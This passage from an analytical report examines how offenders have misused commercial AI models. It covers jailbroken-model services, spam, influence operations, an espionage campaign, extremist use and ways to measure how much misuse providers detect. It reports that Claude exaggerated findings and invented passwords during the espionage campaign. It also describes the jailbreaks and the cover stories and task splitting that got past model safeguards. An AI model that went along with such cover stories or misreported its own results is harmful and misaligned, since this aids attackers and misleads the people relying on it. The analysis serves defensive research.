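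Wrongful bans are harder to count. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals and 0.1% of the bans. The low reversal rates might mean that the company rarely makes mistakes, or that people don't bother to appeal or the reviews are cursory, as No AI Lockout suspects. If only 1% of the bans were wrong, 14,500 people would have lost their accounts unfairly, more than eight times the number who got them back.

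Vetted access reduces some of these burdens, but only for people who qualify. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates on leading models when OpenAI expanded its programme in August.

Restrictions by country send honest customers to the same resellers that offenders can use. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that used resold access, mostly by authors in places such as China where the official services are restricted. Researchers who use resellers can't be sure which model produced their results, and the reseller can read everything they send. Their many harmless requests also make an offender's requests harder to spot in the reseller's traffic.

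## What offenders are known to have done with commercial models

Within months of Kang and colleagues' paper, people on hacking forums were selling access to commercial models with the defences bypassed. Those services have lost much of their appeal. In the best-documented later cases, offenders used the same products as everyone else, and their requests either looked innocent or came with a cover story.

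### The market for jailbroken models in 2023

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for malicious services built on language models. They found 14 for sale in listings posted up to October 2023. They obtained nine of these services, mostly by paying for them, and inspected the code or network traffic to find out which model each one used.

| Service | Price | Model behind it |
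|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with jailbreak prompts |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 |
| DarkGPT | 78 cents for 50 messages | Davinci-003, according to its chat page |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Apparently an open-weight model with no refusals |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Unknown |

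Lin and colleagues also studied free projects of the same kind, which brought the total to 212, and collected 182 jailbreak prompts from them. OpenAI's models were the most common target.

BadGPT charged $120, which would have bought nearly 190,000 of Kang and colleagues' scam emails directly from OpenAI at ChatGPT's 2023 API price. Customers were in effect paying someone else to handle the jailbreak and the account. For a scammer who sent 10,000 emails a month, the fee added 1.2 cents to each email. DarkGPT charged about 1.6 cents per message. Both amounts are below the 2.3 cents per message that personalisation earned in the earlier example, so buying a jailbreak could have been worthwhile if the product worked.

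Some of the services worked. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT wrote malicious code that compiled and antivirus scanners missed, and WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter. Most of the services were bad at building phishing websites.

Lin and colleagues calculated that WormGPT, the best-known service, took in more than $28,000 in two months, equivalent to roughly 230 monthly subscriptions. But when they paid for WormGPT themselves, they never received access, and other buyers complained that they hadn't either. The same happened with FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. WormGPT's revenue is therefore good evidence of demand for a jailbroken model, but does little to show that buyers received one.

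For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas used an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that offenders who adopted AI mostly chose mainstream products over "Dark AI" services like WormGPT. Most jailbreaks worked only briefly, and the researchers saw encouraging signs that providers' defences were limiting new kinds of harm. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made attack scripts were already easy to find. AI made the most difference in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as search-engine spam, social media bots and some romance scams.

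Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude and cheated its customers. The group secretly sent their requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

### Spam and fraud

The clearest case of cheap misuse through an API needed no jailbreak. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* describes a program that posted advertisements in the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. The program sent text from each site to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, with an instruction to act as a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages. The model returned a message that mentioned what the business did. The advertisements promoted a dubious service for improving a site's search ranking. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with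 SEO Spam* reports that the service cost about $30 a month.

By January 2025 the program had targeted more than 420,000 websites and posted to more than 80,000 of them. OpenAI charged 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens for gpt-4o-mini. If each message used 1,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens, writing to all 420,000 sites cost about $100, which one month's fees from four customers would have covered.

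The operators asked OpenAI's model for ordinary marketing text, which it is not trained to refuse. They put most of their effort into beating the websites' defences, particularly CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. They disguised the program as a normal browser, paid CAPTCHA-solving services and routed traffic through many addresses. The model probably helped mainly by varying the wording to get past spam filters, since the operators had already been using templates in 2023.

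AkiraBot also provides a rare figure for how many messages an offender got out of an account. Every version of the program used one of two OpenAI API keys, so each key was used for an average of at least 40,000 delivered messages. At the $20 replacement cost assumed earlier, replacing accounts would have added at most 0.05 cents per message, so even a busy private server would not have been cheaper.

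OpenAI disabled the spammers' API key after SentinelLABS reported it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* says the spam went unnoticed for four months and takes this as a sign that enforcement is often reactive. The program's logs recorded which messages it posted, but not how many businesses paid.

At least one fraud network has also used a model to talk to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The scammers prompted ChatGPT by hand for some of the work and also used an automated chatbot. Schneier and Raghavan predicted in 2023 that models would take over this kind of conversation, but OpenAI called the combination of manual prompting and a chatbot unusual, and people still did part of the work. A better test of the prediction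 would compare how many victims each worker could handle with and without the chatbot.

### Propaganda

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre hired local researchers, who apparently didn't know who they were working for and wrote much of its published material. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge supposedly leaked documents and script audio recordings. Some of their false stories reached enough people that officials publicly denied them.

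The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Fake material made with AI was a minority of the workload. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught.

In their progress reports, the operators also sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. There is some outside support for one claim, that they posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. After a Polish report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested that Poland bar entry to people who professed support for Bandera.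 OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found, but impersonating an education authority doesn't require a language model.

The Iranian campaign relied more on the model's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names between July 2025 and October 2026, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled to write such convincing articles a few years ago. But at least one of the fake journalists posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that anyone can join and that staff don't review before publication.

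The Iranian operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. They had more success with a small number of articles that took real work to place. The price per output hardly matters for a campaign like this, whereas Musser's cost model is based on a propagandist who wants a huge number of cheap posts.

Most of these requests looked like normal office work. The defence that both groups clearly evaded was OpenAI's block on users in their countries, which they got around with VPNs, services that hide a user's location. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes similar requests from accounts in other campaigns, which asked for code to automate social media logins and for help removing links from text and formatting spreadsheets. OpenAI found no evidence that messages from a China-linked campaign against American data centres had spread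 meaningfully beyond the campaign's own activity.

ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI described the operations as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", and an organisation with those resources can easily write a plan without ChatGPT.

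### Hacking with a cover story

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude in a series of computer break-ins. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. These tricks resemble the virtualisation and indirection that Kang and colleagues tested in 2023.

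Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

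Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal suggesting that the failure rate was high. That seems fair, but a few successes against important targets may be enough for a spy agency. To judge how much Claude helped, we would need to know how many of the 30 targets the same people could have broken into without it.

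Anthropic's monitoring detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 through the attackers' repeated use of the model. Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them, but some victims had already lost data before the campaign was detected.

Anthropic's September 2026 report found criminals and lone activists working in much the same way. Some were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. They used Claude to look for exposed passwords and find their way around victims' systems. One of these suspected affiliates broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

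Some of these attackers also avoided paying for accounts by using stolen API keys. ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks for about three weeks on a key stolen from a victim. A French-speaking activist used stolen keys while attacking European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Closing the account behind a stolen key cuts off an honest customer, and the attacker can switch to another key.

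Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the nine months its report covers, in which someone used a model's answers to train another model. It partly credits the models' extra safeguards, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months. Another criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. That group, at least, seems to have thought it couldn't get what it wanted from a model that was free to download.

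### Boko Haram

The most serious documented use for violence was by members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members and published the results in July 2026. The interviewees said they had used tools including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Both main factions used AI for help with weapons, planning attacks, avoiding detection and reviewing missions afterwards.

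Juelich found that chatbot use extended well beyond a few curious commanders. In an interview published in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, she described dedicated AI units and organised training in how to use chatbots. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the Islamic State supplied paid subscriptions, so money was not much of an obstacle. Researchers quoted by DW found that some extremists elsewhere split the cost of a ChatGPT subscription, so money is not much of an obstacle for them either.

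One former member told Juelich, in a quotation published by ADF Magazine, that a chatbot would simply explain how to build a bomb when asked. Other members described getting around safeguards. The interviewees were last active in 2024, before companies introduced their strongest filters, so their accounts are poor evidence about today's defences. In the newer GAO audit, four chatbots produced attack plans in 2026, which suggests that the problem persists.

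Interviews can reveal misuse that providers missed and so left out of their own reports. But former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and a detailed answer can still be wrong. To show that a chatbot made an attack possible or deadlier, a researcher would need the conversation with the chatbot and some idea of what the group could have done without it, using its existing bomb-makers and manuals.

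### A poor sample of misuse

Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, and that they aren't typical. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have a clear incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. An AI provider has mixed incentives, because a dramatic case can make its model look capable and its investigators look skilled, but also shows that its defences failed. Published cases could therefore make misuse look either more or less serious than it is.

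Larger samples have similar problems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts whose activity could be described in enough detail. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

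The proportion that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score adds points for the offender's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so it isn't a measure of harm, and someone who writes working malware but never uses it can still score highly.

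The figures for how long offenders kept their access probably overstate the typical case, because an operation that lasts for months leaves more evidence and is more newsworthy than one that loses its account on the first day. The average spammer may therefore get far fewer messages per key than AkiraBot's 40,000.

A ban doesn't show that the offender stopped. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI was finding more and more offenders who appeared to use several models. Each provider sees only its own part of such an operation, so it can't tell whether banning the offender made much difference.

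The forum research avoids some of these problems because providers didn't choose its cases. But it leaves out governments and organised crime groups, and people who make good money from a method may not discuss it on a forum. Its finding of little disruption and Anthropic's reports of serious break-ins could both be right if a few capable groups gain a lot from AI while most petty criminals gain little.

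### Data that would help

The most useful missing number is the share of offenders that a provider catches. Independent testers could measure it by opening accounts without telling the provider which ones are theirs, then imitating real spammers or hackers while making sure that nothing they produced reached a victim. If the provider caught 30 out of 100, its detection rate would probably be between 22% and 40%. If it had also caught 832 real offenders, it could estimate that there were about 2,800 in total, with a range of 2,100 to 3,800. The testers should also record how much each account produced before it was closed, because the cost estimates depend on it.

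The accuracy of the result would depend on how closely the testers imitated real offenders, who learn from their bans, use stolen API keys and mix harmful requests with ordinary ones. Testers who behaved more crudely would be caught too easily.

Another method, which biologists use to count wild animals, compares two independent searches. Suppose a provider finds 200 spam operations, outside researchers find 50, and 10 are on both lists. The provider found 10 of the researchers' 50, which suggests that it catches one in five and that there are about 1,000 operations in total. The true number is probably higher, because operations that are easy for one group to find are usually easy for the other.

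Researchers could test whether bans reduce harm by counting an operation's output before and after a ban. AkiraBot would have been a good case, because SentinelLABS knew the domains it advertised and OpenAI knew when it had disabled the bot's API key. If new messages had continued at the same rate with text from another model, the ban would have achieved very little. If the spammer had gone back to a fixed template, the change in replies or sales would have shown what the model was worth to them.

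Measuring losses would require help from police and banks. When police seize a scam operation's computers, they could look for chat histories and payment records and compare the money taken per worker before and after the scammers adopted a model. They would also need to compare similar operations that didn't use one, because losses can rise for other reasons. Providers could help by keeping the relevant records when they ban a fraud operation and sharing them with investigators, who could then match the messages to people who reported losing money.
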